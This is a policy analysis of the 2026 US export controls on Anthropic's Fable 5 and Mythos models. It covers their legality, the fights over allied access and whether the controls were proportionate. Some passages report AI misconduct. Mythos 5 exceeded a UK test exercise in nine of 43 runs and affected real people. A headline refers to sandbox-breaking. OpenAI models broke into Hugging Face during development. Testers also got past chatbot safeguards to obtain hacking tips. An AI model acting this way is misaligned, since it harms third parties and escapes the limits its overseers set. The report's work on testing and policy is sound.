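The Harvard Law Review describes the Berman Amendment, which exempts informational materials from emergency powers, as a limit that the export regulations lack. That is only partly true of the June order. One of Lutnick's two grounds for the order is section 4817, which Commerce cannot use to control any technology covered by the same list of exemptions. If Fable's answers are informational materials, that ground has the same weakness as emergency powers.

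A 2019 executive order on foreign threats to American communications technology is an even worse fit. It was designed to deal with imports from foreign adversaries, but Commerce wanted to stop an American company from serving foreigners, including those in allied countries.

These exemptions reflect a concern about free speech. The government and software developers fought over the issue in the 1990s, when export rules covered strong encryption. In the best-known case, brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, a panel of appeal judges held in 1999 that encryption source code was protected speech. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. Hoefer thinks governments came out of that period able to control intangible code. Whether they can control what a model writes is a newer question, and an American customer who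 wants to read the model's answers might be better placed to raise it in court than a foreigner abroad.

Anthropic might have made a different free-speech argument, that Commerce was punishing it for criticising the government. It won on that argument against the Pentagon on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin ruled that labelling the company a supply chain risk was illegal (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" and had no articulable basis for believing it would sabotage its model.

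The ruling shows that a judge may examine the basis for a national security claim. It would not have decided the export case, though, because Commerce could cite Amazon's report and the NSA's tests, whatever their merits. The government was expected to contest the ruling, and a narrower case was still pending in a Washington appeals court.

### The Remote Access Security Act

A U.S. House bill, the *Remote Access Security Act*, would remove much of the uncertainty by letting the Commerce Department control "remote access" as well as exports. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from a different location than the item, if the Secretary of Commerce decides that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy.

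The sponsors were worried about Chinese companies renting chips, but the definition is not limited to chips. It would apply to the firm in Toronto, and probably to the student in Los Angeles unless he was in the data centre.

The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a companion bill in December 2025, which went to the Senate Banking Committee. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reported in mid-November 2026 that the Senate had not yet passed the legislation. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

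Many lawyers see the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks this power today. WilmerHale adds that BIS pushed for the bill, apparently believing that it needed new authority. This is useful but not conclusive evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt. Sen. McCormick's office announced the Senate version in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which says only that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address" remote access.

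The bill would not fix other problems with the June order. Section 744.22 would still concern military intelligence in a handful of countries, and courts would still have to address free speech questions. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access, but it could argue that a private letter to one company is not a regulation.

### Legion's lawsuit and the questions from Congress

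Anthropic did not go to court over the June order, but its customer Legion LegalTech sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, as in the Toronto example. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 Act and the emergency powers law. It also argued that the model's answers were informational materials.

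Challenging the government's powers was probably Legion's best strategy, because the 2018 Act shields export control decisions from most ordinary judicial review. The company asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime. It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", which may have been exaggerated, since Anthropic's older models were still available. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, feared that the government could later treat OpenAI or another developer the same way, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

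On 7 July, Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* that Lutnick had withdrawn the controls a week after Legion sued, and that Legion had dropped its claims. The judge never ruled on the claims.

Congress has not received many answers either. On 18 June, House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and House Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick 12 questions, which Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence there was of a military-intelligence risk, whether Commerce had followed the process for emerging technologies, and whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities. They also asked whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem and who would decide when access could resume.

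The members asked for a reply by 26 June, but no reply has become public. Kessler addressed a few of the same issues when he testified in July. He mentioned the interagency process and said that Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risks rather than on a phone call. He also said that such assessments happen at CAISI, the department's testing body, but he did not make the assessment public.

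The central questions remain open: whether a model served from an American data centre is controlled technology, whether using it is a release, and whether Commerce can skip the identification process when it wants to act quickly. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Commerce could make a future letter much easier to defend by limiting it to the model's weights, or to named customers with links to Chinese or Russian military intelligence.

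Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process. A developer that doubted that BIS had such tools could refuse to cooperate, wait for a letter and sue, but its model might be offline for weeks before a judge ruled. Anthropic chose to negotiate, even though it had good legal arguments and was already suing the Pentagon.

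## Which foreign governments should have access, and who decides?

Anthropic now consults Washington about which foreign governments may use its most capable models, whether or not the Commerce Department had the legal power it claimed in June. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, only to approved American organisations. It left out the UK AI Security Institute, which had tested the company's earlier models before release. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models from then on.

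RUSI argues that a proper debate about access has to settle who gets it, how and when. The answers depend on what a government wants the model for.

| Purpose | Who would use the model | What they need | When they need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing its dangers | A small team of specialists | The model with and without its safeguards | Before release, for a few weeks |
| Defending the country's own systems | Cyber agencies, banks, utilities | A model that can hunt for flaws without filters blocking it | Before attackers have a comparable model |
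| Public services and the economy | Hospitals, ministries, companies | An ordinary model with its filters on | After release, without sudden interruptions |

A government that gets one kind of access may still lack the others. British testers could examine Mythos for weeks while no British bank could use it, and a hospital that only wants Fable 5 to summarise patient notes does not need Mythos. RUSI suggests borrowing old rules from information security, such as giving people only the access their task requires and ending it when the task is done. Under those rules, a foreign tester should get an unfiltered model for a limited time but would rarely need a copy of the weights.

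Trump's June order uses the term "trusted partners", which RUSI describes as a political designation used in place of a technical one. The term does not specify which safeguards will be turned off for a partner or how long its access will last. In August, Axios reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify for early access under the unpublished framework.

### The British case

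Britain had a better claim than most countries to test American models. Its AI Security Institute says that in April 2024 it agreed with its American counterpart to test advanced models jointly and share access to them. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have had access to both Mythos and Fable before release.

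The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that British government testers got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. When OpenAI fixes a flaw they find, its American customers are safer too. Government institutes can also know things about threats that a company doesn't. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* cites their access to national security information as a reason to involve them.

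One British test did harm, however. The institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately left internet access on, as was their standard practice at the time, and that the model's cyber safeguards were off. The institute disclosed the incident on 4 August and has since changed the practice.

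An American official could reasonably cite this as a reason to be careful with foreign testers. But Anthropic and OpenAI have had similar accidents in their own tests, so it is a better argument for strict containment everywhere than for excluding the British. The runs were also informative. Anthropic reviewed all nine transcripts to learn about the model's alignment, and the institute published its own investigation alongside.

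Anthropic gave no public reason for withholding Mythos 5.1. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the Financial Times' report, says some Whitehall officials suspected, without confirmation, that the US administration had asked the company to do so. They worried about the economy as well as security. The Financial Times had reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the effects of losing access to the newest models.

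The suspicion looked much stronger on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose account Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The office has no power to compel a company, but after June neither developer could be sure that the government would take no further action if it refused.

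A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

Giving US agencies access first makes some sense. If they used a new model to search a military network and found a way in, they would want to close it before anyone abroad could find it, and even friendly governments spy on each other. If the British got access a month later, the Americans would have that month to make repairs.

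The explanation fits the facts less well. American organisations outside government already had Mythos 5.1, and it is hard to see why a British government laboratory with vetted staff would be more likely to leak or misuse it than all of them. The institute had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shortly before its release in early September, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told IT Pro (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). That is consistent with a policy of letting US agencies test first only if they had already finished testing Astra. Two teams can also test a hosted model at the same time, so the US doesn't need to make the UK wait while it does its own testing.

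British ministers publicly played down the dispute while lobbying in private. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that the institute would be able to test the most powerful models before release after all. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites a report in The Telegraph that the restored access covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and London-based Google DeepMind. Narayan partly credited a summit with King Charles III that had brought together ministers and technology executives.

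The institute then tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released them in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). So in practice, Britain had regained access within about ten weeks of the launch of the model it had missed.

It is less clear how secure that access is. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan attributed the access to "the conversations we've had" and told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A new National Cyber Director or a trade dispute could presumably end it quickly. Other governments would also find it hard to copy an arrangement that resulted partly from a royal summit.

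The reversal covers testing, but Britain also wants access for other uses. In the spring the government was in talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos for British businesses, and banks were among those asking for faster access, according to the Financial Times' *UK in talks with Anthropic over Mythos access for banks*. Narayan said in October that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in official systems. Such work needs dependable access to good models long after testing ends.

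### Europe, Australia and the Emirates

Before the June order, Anthropic had been widening foreign access for defenders. Project Glasswing began with only American participants, which annoyed foreign diplomats, but by June Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to 200 institutions in 15 countries, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026). After Lutnick lifted the controls, the company and the administration continued the expansion. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes a plan to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries and notes that Commerce kept the power to withdraw access.

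The European Commission wanted access to Mythos through Glasswing, and its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 1 July that it looked forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic. Meanwhile, it had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's model for cyber defenders. The Commission had sent a delegation to Washington to plan a wider dialogue on technology, but Regnier said European legislation was not up for negotiation.

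ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got Mythos 5 on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic had launched the model on 9 June and had already replaced it with Mythos 5.1. Chinese models trail American ones by an average of six and a half months. If the lag is the same in hacking, ENISA lost nearly half of the period in which defenders have a better model than most attackers. Some European organisations already had the older Mythos Preview, but three months is still a long wait for an ally's main cyber agency.

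The Commission is in an awkward position because it is also a regulator. RUSI notes that its powers under the EU's AI Act have a published legal basis, unlike the classified American threshold. But RUSI also says that developers are reluctant to give the Commission's AI Office access because it regulates them. A company might hesitate to help defenders whose colleagues could investigate it. The Act may not help with a model available only in the United States either, since it mainly covers models placed on the European market.

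In November Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, said that Australia should have priority access to the most capable American AI tools. She thought the administration had been wrong to withhold Mythos from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* also reports that she called for a unified "Western stack" of software.

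She argues that the United States already relies on these allies. The Five Eyes share some of their most sensitive intelligence, so they have people with security clearances and long practice at handling secrets. That is a good reason to trust their agencies with a model, but a weaker reason to trust an Australian bank or power company, which would need the model for defence and may have no cleared staff.

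David Wroe, who directs AI security at the Australian organisation Good Ancestors, welcomed Trahan's remarks but understood why American companies and officials were cautious. He wants the United States to build AI infrastructure in other trusted countries, and Anthropic is considering Australia as a site for training its models. A data centre would give Australia some bargaining power. It would also put valuable model weights in another country, and Leicht warns in *Cut off* that many governments outside the United States have not started to think about securing data centres.

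The United Arab Emirates has asked for a say in the rules. Omran Sharaf, its assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, told Axios that "trusted partners and strategic partners" should help design controls, so that countries apply similar standards and none has controls imposed on it. The UAE is outside the Five Eyes, so Trahan's proposal would not help it. Helping to design the controls would at least let it learn what a country must do to qualify. Washington might object that a government involved in setting the criteria will favor ones it can meet.

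### Who should decide?

Under the approach the White House took in September, US agencies get access before foreign partners. This limits how many people have early access, which should reduce leaks, but it doesn't address weaknesses at the developers themselves. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the British institute, told The Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

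The effect on defence abroad depends on the length of the wait. The executive order allows US agencies up to 30 days, which is about 15% of a lead of six and a half months. An ally could probably accept that if the limit were firm. An open-ended wait is much worse, because a foreign agency cannot plan repairs or hire staff around a model that may arrive next week or next year. It also leaves security holes that affect Americans, since American companies use software and suppliers in allied countries.

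Tiered access would admit trusted partners sooner and give fewer of them the more sensitive capabilities. Glasswing already works roughly this way, and Trahan's proposal for the Five Eyes is similar. The risk of leaks depends on how well recipients are vetted. Anthropic's dispute with US officials over a South Korean telecoms company showed that officials can have concerns about an organisation even in an allied country, so a list of friendly countries would not be enough and each recipient has to be vetted individually.

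It is currently hard to tell who decides which foreign governments get access. Anthropic chooses its partners, Commerce can require licences, and the National Cyber Director's office can ask for a delay. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* cites a July CNBC report that a new White House cybersecurity initiative called Gold Eagle might let the administration decide which organisations get early access. A single office would at least give foreign ministries one place to contact. But RUSI wants to know what the criteria are and how a country denied access can appeal, and creating an office would not by itself settle either question.

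Many Europeans would prefer common standards with mutual recognition, in which countries agree on how to test a model and then accept each other's results. Aviation regulators similarly rely on foreign authorities' inspections of aircraft. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the United Nations in September that he wanted a "single set of global principles and standards", and he plans to make this the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency (LBC, *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*). Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, a former acting US commerce secretary, wants the international network of safety institutes to review even the leading models (Kerry 2026, *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*).

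In May the British and Australian AI institutes agreed to work together on evaluation methods and share research findings, according to the AI Security Institute. Britain also planned to publish its best practice on evaluation for a meeting of the institutes in July (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)).

The more testers have access to a model, the more places it could leak from. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* describes research by Louise Marie Hurel and colleagues, who found that outside evaluators' access varies enormously between countries and companies, without even an agreed vocabulary, and that this itself creates a security problem. Any mutual recognition scheme should therefore begin with rules for the testers' computers and staff.

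The American threshold is also an obstacle because it is classified, and Germany cannot sensibly recognise a test if it is not allowed to see the pass mark. The Five Eyes could solve this by sharing the threshold among cleared officials, which makes them a more realistic starting point than the G20. Trump's rejection of global rules may rule out the larger scheme for now, but a quiet agreement between a few testing agencies would require far fewer concessions from him.

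If governments don't agree on who should have access, companies decide. They know their customers and can act quickly, and Anthropic got Mythos Preview to defenders abroad well before any government had a procedure for it. This may be the fastest arrangement for patching. But a company has reasons to favour customers who pay well, and it has no access to the intelligence reports that might cast suspicion on a harmless-looking applicant. Its promises also do little to protect an ally, because Commerce can overrule them. Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend cloud services in Europe, but a lawsuit could take months, and a ministry that relied on the service would need it back the same day.

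None of these arrangements suits every purpose. For testing, I would let a few allied institutes work alongside US agencies under the same security rules, because they are small teams and their findings improve the product. Defenders need to be vetted case by case, and any American head start needs a published time limit. For ordinary use with the filters on, a nationality rule would restrict hospitals and software companies, while determined spies would keep buying accounts under false names.

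### Building or buying elsewhere

The June cut-off affected allies who had never asked for Mythos and were only paying for Fable 5. It also undercut the administration's effort, under a July 2025 executive order, to sell allies ready-made packages of American chips, models and software. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that the government's willingness to remove its best models "arbitrarily and abruptly" showed that the strategy behind the programme no longer mattered to decision-makers.

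Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology sovereignty, called the cut-off "another wake-up call" for Europe. Sovereignty here means having enough control over AI that a foreign government cannot switch it off. Kerry counts 46 countries putting public money into about 135 projects of this kind. Britain is putting £500 million directly into British AI companies and £1.1 billion into hardware. According to RUSI, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" British frontier model.

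Kerry saw allies react this way in 2013, when he was running the Commerce Department and Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance. President Obama reassured the public that one of the programmes did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries, and European governments began looking for alternatives to American technology. European judges have since struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States.

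The comparison supports Kerry's warning about trust, but American companies still dominate the European cloud market more than a decade later, because distrust did not produce a European rival of the same quality. The same may happen with frontier models. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI* notes that none of the countries investing in their own models has matched the leading American or Chinese ones. It recommends that Australia put its money into critical minerals, data centres and specialised data, and use them to shape its access to American models.

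A country can protect itself without building a frontier model. It can keep a second supplier, run an open-weight model on its own machines for essential services, and make sure hospitals and power stations can still work if the best model suddenly becomes unavailable. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) focuses mainly on the danger to critical infrastructure. A backup six months behind the best model would be poor at finding new software flaws but adequate for most office work.

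Some allies will cooperate with Washington and hedge at the same time. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals, in the same month that the United States cut them off from Fable. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments' attitude to the American technology they could not get was "We'll build around what we can't." Cohere has a commercial interest in selling them an alternative, but joining Pax Silica while paying for sovereign models is consistent with his description.

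The cheapest alternative to American models is often Chinese. RUSI reports that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, that Singapore's national programme builds on it, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. If American restrictions push more governments towards these models, the United States will lose sales and some influence over how other countries use AI.

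### What if China restricts its models too?

That alternative may not last. In July 2026, a Business Standard column described reports that China's commerce ministry had called in large technology companies to discuss whether and how to restrict exports of their best models. Officials also wanted to limit who could invest in Chinese AI start-ups, and had told Moonshot to get approval before accepting foreign venture capital. Some months earlier, Chinese legal scholars had met to outline an economic security law that might let the government confine frontier systems to China or keep them from the public.

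These were only discussions, and China would give up a lot by acting on them, because free models win it goodwill and customers in places where American companies charge too much or won't sell. The columnist takes China's willingness to consider this as a sign that its security concerns may be genuine. But China may also have other motives, since its companies might earn more by selling hosted access than by giving weights away, and Beijing may want a restriction of its own to bargain with.

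A country such as Nigeria or Brazil can tolerate an American restriction alone because it can download a Chinese model that is some months behind. If China also kept its best models at home, the country would still have every model it had already downloaded, but those would become outdated. After two years, its banks might be searching their software for flaws with a model from 2026 while a hostile intelligence service used one from 2028.

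Its government would then have to ask Washington or Beijing for access, and either could want something in return, such as minerals, a military base or a vote at the United Nations. A Nigerian commentary, News Times' *No longer a fable, not a myth either* (2026), says access to the most capable AI is becoming subject to "alliance politics", and concludes that computing capacity, local models and research are becoming core parts of national power. Few poorer countries could afford all three.

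The security benefit of restrictions by both powers is that Iran, Russia and criminal gangs could no longer download each new Chinese model for free, so American limits on access would delay them for longer. But the restrictions would mostly hurt countries that had attacked nobody. The two governments could reduce this harm by releasing older models on a fixed schedule, or by giving defenders in third countries hosted access to newer ones. Other countries could also pool their money and chips to maintain a good open model together. Britain said in April that it would work with France, Germany, Canada and other "middle powers" on AI security, but sharing test methods is far cheaper than training a competitive model.

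## Are the restrictions proportionate to the threat?

A rule that mostly burdens harmless people can still be worth having, if the danger is serious and nothing milder would deal with it. Courts in Canada and much of Europe check this with a proportionality test, which a measure passes only if it meets four conditions:

1. The government has a legitimate aim.
2. The measure actually advances that aim.
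3. No less restrictive measure would work about as well.
4. The benefit is worth the cost.

American courts don't generally review export controls this way, so a measure can fail the test and still be lawful. But the test helps make vague complaints more precise. For example, Legion LegalTech's lawsuit cited a reviewer who thought the June order disproportionate and "way out of line", according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. That could mean that the order did no good, that a less restrictive measure would have worked, or that its harms outweighed its benefits, and each of these claims depends on different facts.

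| | The June order | Excluding foreign nationals from AI companies | Mandatory testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Yes, if the stated aim was the real one | Yes | Yes |
| Advances the aim | Doubtful | Partly | Partly; misses accidents during development |
| Nothing milder would do | Hard to defend after the first few days | Fails | Probably passes |
| Worth the cost | Probably not, unless the NSA found more than Amazon did | Probably not | Yes, if the wait is short |
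| Fact that would decide it | What the NSA got Fable 5 to do | How many leaks it would stop that access checks would miss | How often the tests find dangers that developers missed |

### The June order

Lutnick said he wanted to keep a hacking tool away from foreign military intelligence. That is a legitimate aim, but it is harder to show that the order advanced it. A hacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could switch to another model, and Anthropic found that several other models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could reproduce everything in Amazon's report.

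In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, said nobody could give Fable the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for all the security bugs. He said only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack. If he is right, the shutdown had almost no effect on attackers' abilities. But if the NSA got Mythos-level hacking out of Fable, attackers lost a capability they could not easily replace.

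A flaw in Fable's filters also did not justify withdrawing Mythos 5, which lacked the cyber filters and went only to vetted partners. A fear of leaks or copying would explain that part of the order better. Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* cites reports that officials worried about foreign actors distilling the models, which a shutdown prevents while it lasts.

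The order does worst on the third condition. Officials called it a last resort, but they had spent only hours trying alternatives. Anthropic could, for example, have sent every question about software security to an older model until a better filter was ready, while lawyers and hospitals went on using Fable. It is not publicly known whether either side suggested this. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that export controls usually target a defined use, such as developing a weapon, whereas this order suspended a whole model for all foreign nationals.

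A weekend's shutdown while experts read Amazon's report would be much easier to defend than an 18-day one. Trump told Axios on 19 June that he no longer considered Anthropic a national security threat, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *На уряд США подали до суду через заборону Claude Fable 5*. The controls on Fable lasted another 11 days. Trump may have been talking about the company's attitude, and government testers were still asking for changes to the filters. But officials never explained publicly why those changes required a complete shutdown.

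### What did the 18 days cost?

Nobody has published a full account of the costs, but Anthropic's later results give an upper limit for its lost sales. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter. That implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion, or an average of $2.3 billion every 18 days. Since sales were rising, the figure for late June was probably closer to $2.7 billion.

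The actual loss must have been far smaller, because that figure includes all the older models, which stayed on sale. If Fable would have increased Anthropic's sales by a tenth, the company lost less than $300 million.

The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated the longer-term damage in *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). It kept its forecast of Anthropic's annual revenue in May 2027 at $93 billion. But it cut its pessimistic estimate of the company's market value from $750 billion to $627 billion, because investors now knew the government could switch off Anthropic's best product. After Commerce lifted the order, the pessimistic estimate recovered to about $720 billion. Anthropic priced its share offering on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected.

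The prospectus for that offering warned investors that the government could take similar action again and cause "significant reputational harm", according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

Some descriptions of the damage to customers seem exaggerated. Ashish Tandon, who runs the security company Indusface, told Business Standard that the government had revoked a technology that "hundreds of millions already used". That may be true of AI chatbots in general, but Fable was three days old, so few companies could have rebuilt their operations around it. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* raises a more convincing worry about the future. Indian IT firms build systems for clients around the world on a handful of American models, and now have to plan for losing one overnight.

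The critics' main concern was the loss to defenders. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter, organised by Stamos, asking the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* shows how such models can help defenders. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in one version of Firefox. A weaker Anthropic model had earlier helped to find 22 security-sensitive bugs in another version.

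But the order did not cover Mythos Preview. Defenders lost Mythos 5, which was modestly better, and Fable, whose filters were so strict that security experts joked about them on launch day. Approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back after 14 days, about 7% of the American lead over Chinese models. Foreign defenders waited longer, and Americans share some of the harm from that delay. Scientific American points out that attackers can enter American systems through a weaker partner abroad. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, told the magazine that American cyber defence depends on effective protection for business partners, many of them in other countries.

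The open letter called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at hacking, and also said that defenders needed the best tools. According to SC Media, Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security start-up, said these statements "contradict each other". If other models were nearly as good, defenders could have used them for 18 days, and if they weren't good enough, attackers would have badly wanted Fable too. However, attackers can switch models more easily, since a bank may forbid its security team to send code to a Chinese company and a criminal has no such rule.

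Stamos and Katie Moussouris, the security expert who reviewed Amazon's findings for Anthropic, were more worried about the precedent. They feared that developers would try to avoid similar treatment by removing abilities that defenders rely on. Some of this happened to Fable. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the model blocked basic biology questions and more coding tasks after its return. But Anthropic still released stronger bug-hunting models to approved organisations in September and November.

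The direct costs look more like hundreds of millions of dollars than tens of billions, plus a loss of trust abroad that is very hard to put a dollar figure on. Assuming a total cost of $1 billion, the shutdown would have been worth it if it reduced the chance of a $100 billion attack by one percentage point. On 12 June, after a warning from one of Anthropic's largest investors, an official could reasonably have believed that it might do so. Once Anthropic had compared Fable with weaker models, justifying that belief required evidence the public has not seen.

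### Excluding foreign nationals from AI companies

Preventing espionage is a legitimate aim, and excluding foreign nationals would prevent some of it. A rule against all non-citizens would have kept out the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room, but not an American who had taken a bribe.

The policy is disproportionate because checks based on access would work about as well. Even the Commerce Department seems to have found a general restriction on foreign staff unnecessary. It exempted foreign staff working with Mythos 5 at Anthropic and approved companies, according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026), while most of Anthropic's American customers were still waiting for Fable.

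Supporters of exclusion could reply that background checks don't work well on someone who has spent most of their life in a country that won't share its records. That is a good reason to keep some people away from model weights, but a company can do that without firing them.

The number of researchers lost to the restrictions is unknown but could be large. A series of thefts by carefully vetted foreign staff would considerably strengthen the case for exclusion, but the public record contains no such series.

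### Mandatory testing before release

Compulsory testing would probably not have prevented the June crisis. Quartz reported that, according to Anthropic, the US government, the British institute and other testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the models before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Amazon found its narrower method within days. A test before release also would not have stopped OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face, because that happened during development.

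Testing can still find serious flaws, as the British institute has shown with OpenAI's models. The largest American developers already allow it, so a legal duty would mainly affect developers that refuse and any that stop allowing it when a rival is about to launch. A voluntary scheme cannot compel either group, so compulsory testing probably meets the third condition.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that mandates make companies safer. He told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that regulation can create "a sort of false baseline of safety", where companies meet the minimum and stop competing to do better. That could happen where customers can see which product is safer, but an AI company's customers can't easily tell, and many of the people at risk from an attack aren't customers. A minimum standard would at least protect them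 from the most careless developer.

The harm from a review depends mostly on how long people have to wait for the model. The R Street Institute says Trump cut a planned 90-day review to 30 days after industry leaders argued that it would slow American AI relative to China. Ninety days is nearly half the American lead over China, so a 30-day wait is much easier to accept, especially if hospitals, banks and utilities can use the model to repair their systems while everyone else waits.

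### Would slower American companies help China?

In a post on 21 September, Trump named China as the main threat and wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" David Sacks, his former AI adviser, has also argued that heavy regulation would make America lose its lead. Kate Koren of CSIS, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters in June that the longer American companies had no settled way to release new models widely, the more likely China was to catch up.

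The usual reply is that Chinese developers learn from American models, so slower American progress would slow them too. An article in Business Standard cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who compares the United States to a speedboat and China to a water-skier behind it, slowing down when the boat does.

How far this is true depends on how much of China's progress comes from distillation, which nobody outside the Chinese companies knows. Suppose American developers stopped improving their models for three months. If China continued at full speed, its lag would shrink from six and a half months to three and a half. If half of its progress depended on new American models, it would shrink only to five.

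Even if Chinese companies depended heavily on distillation, a long American pause would erase most of the US lead, because they could keep copying the models already on sale. Copying would not take them past the American models, however. They would need their own research and chips for that.

Unlike a pause, pre-release testing lets a developer train its next model while officials test the last one. Chinese companies cannot distil a model through public accounts before it goes on sale, so a 30-day wait also delays copying by up to 30 days. Trump's objection applies better to his own administration's June order, which took a finished American model off the market while Kimi K2.7 remained available.

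### Controls without a border

R Street argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. Inspectors can check a machine's serial number or visit the factory that bought it, but an AI company's account records don't show a customer's nationality, and an American can forward a model's answers to someone abroad.

R Street is right that Commerce could not separate foreigners from Americans this way. But a developer can block access to a hosted model at its own servers, as Anthropic did when it cut off the whole world in one evening. The government can control a hosted model quite effectively if it is willing to cut off Americans as well, but doing so makes the control much harder to justify.

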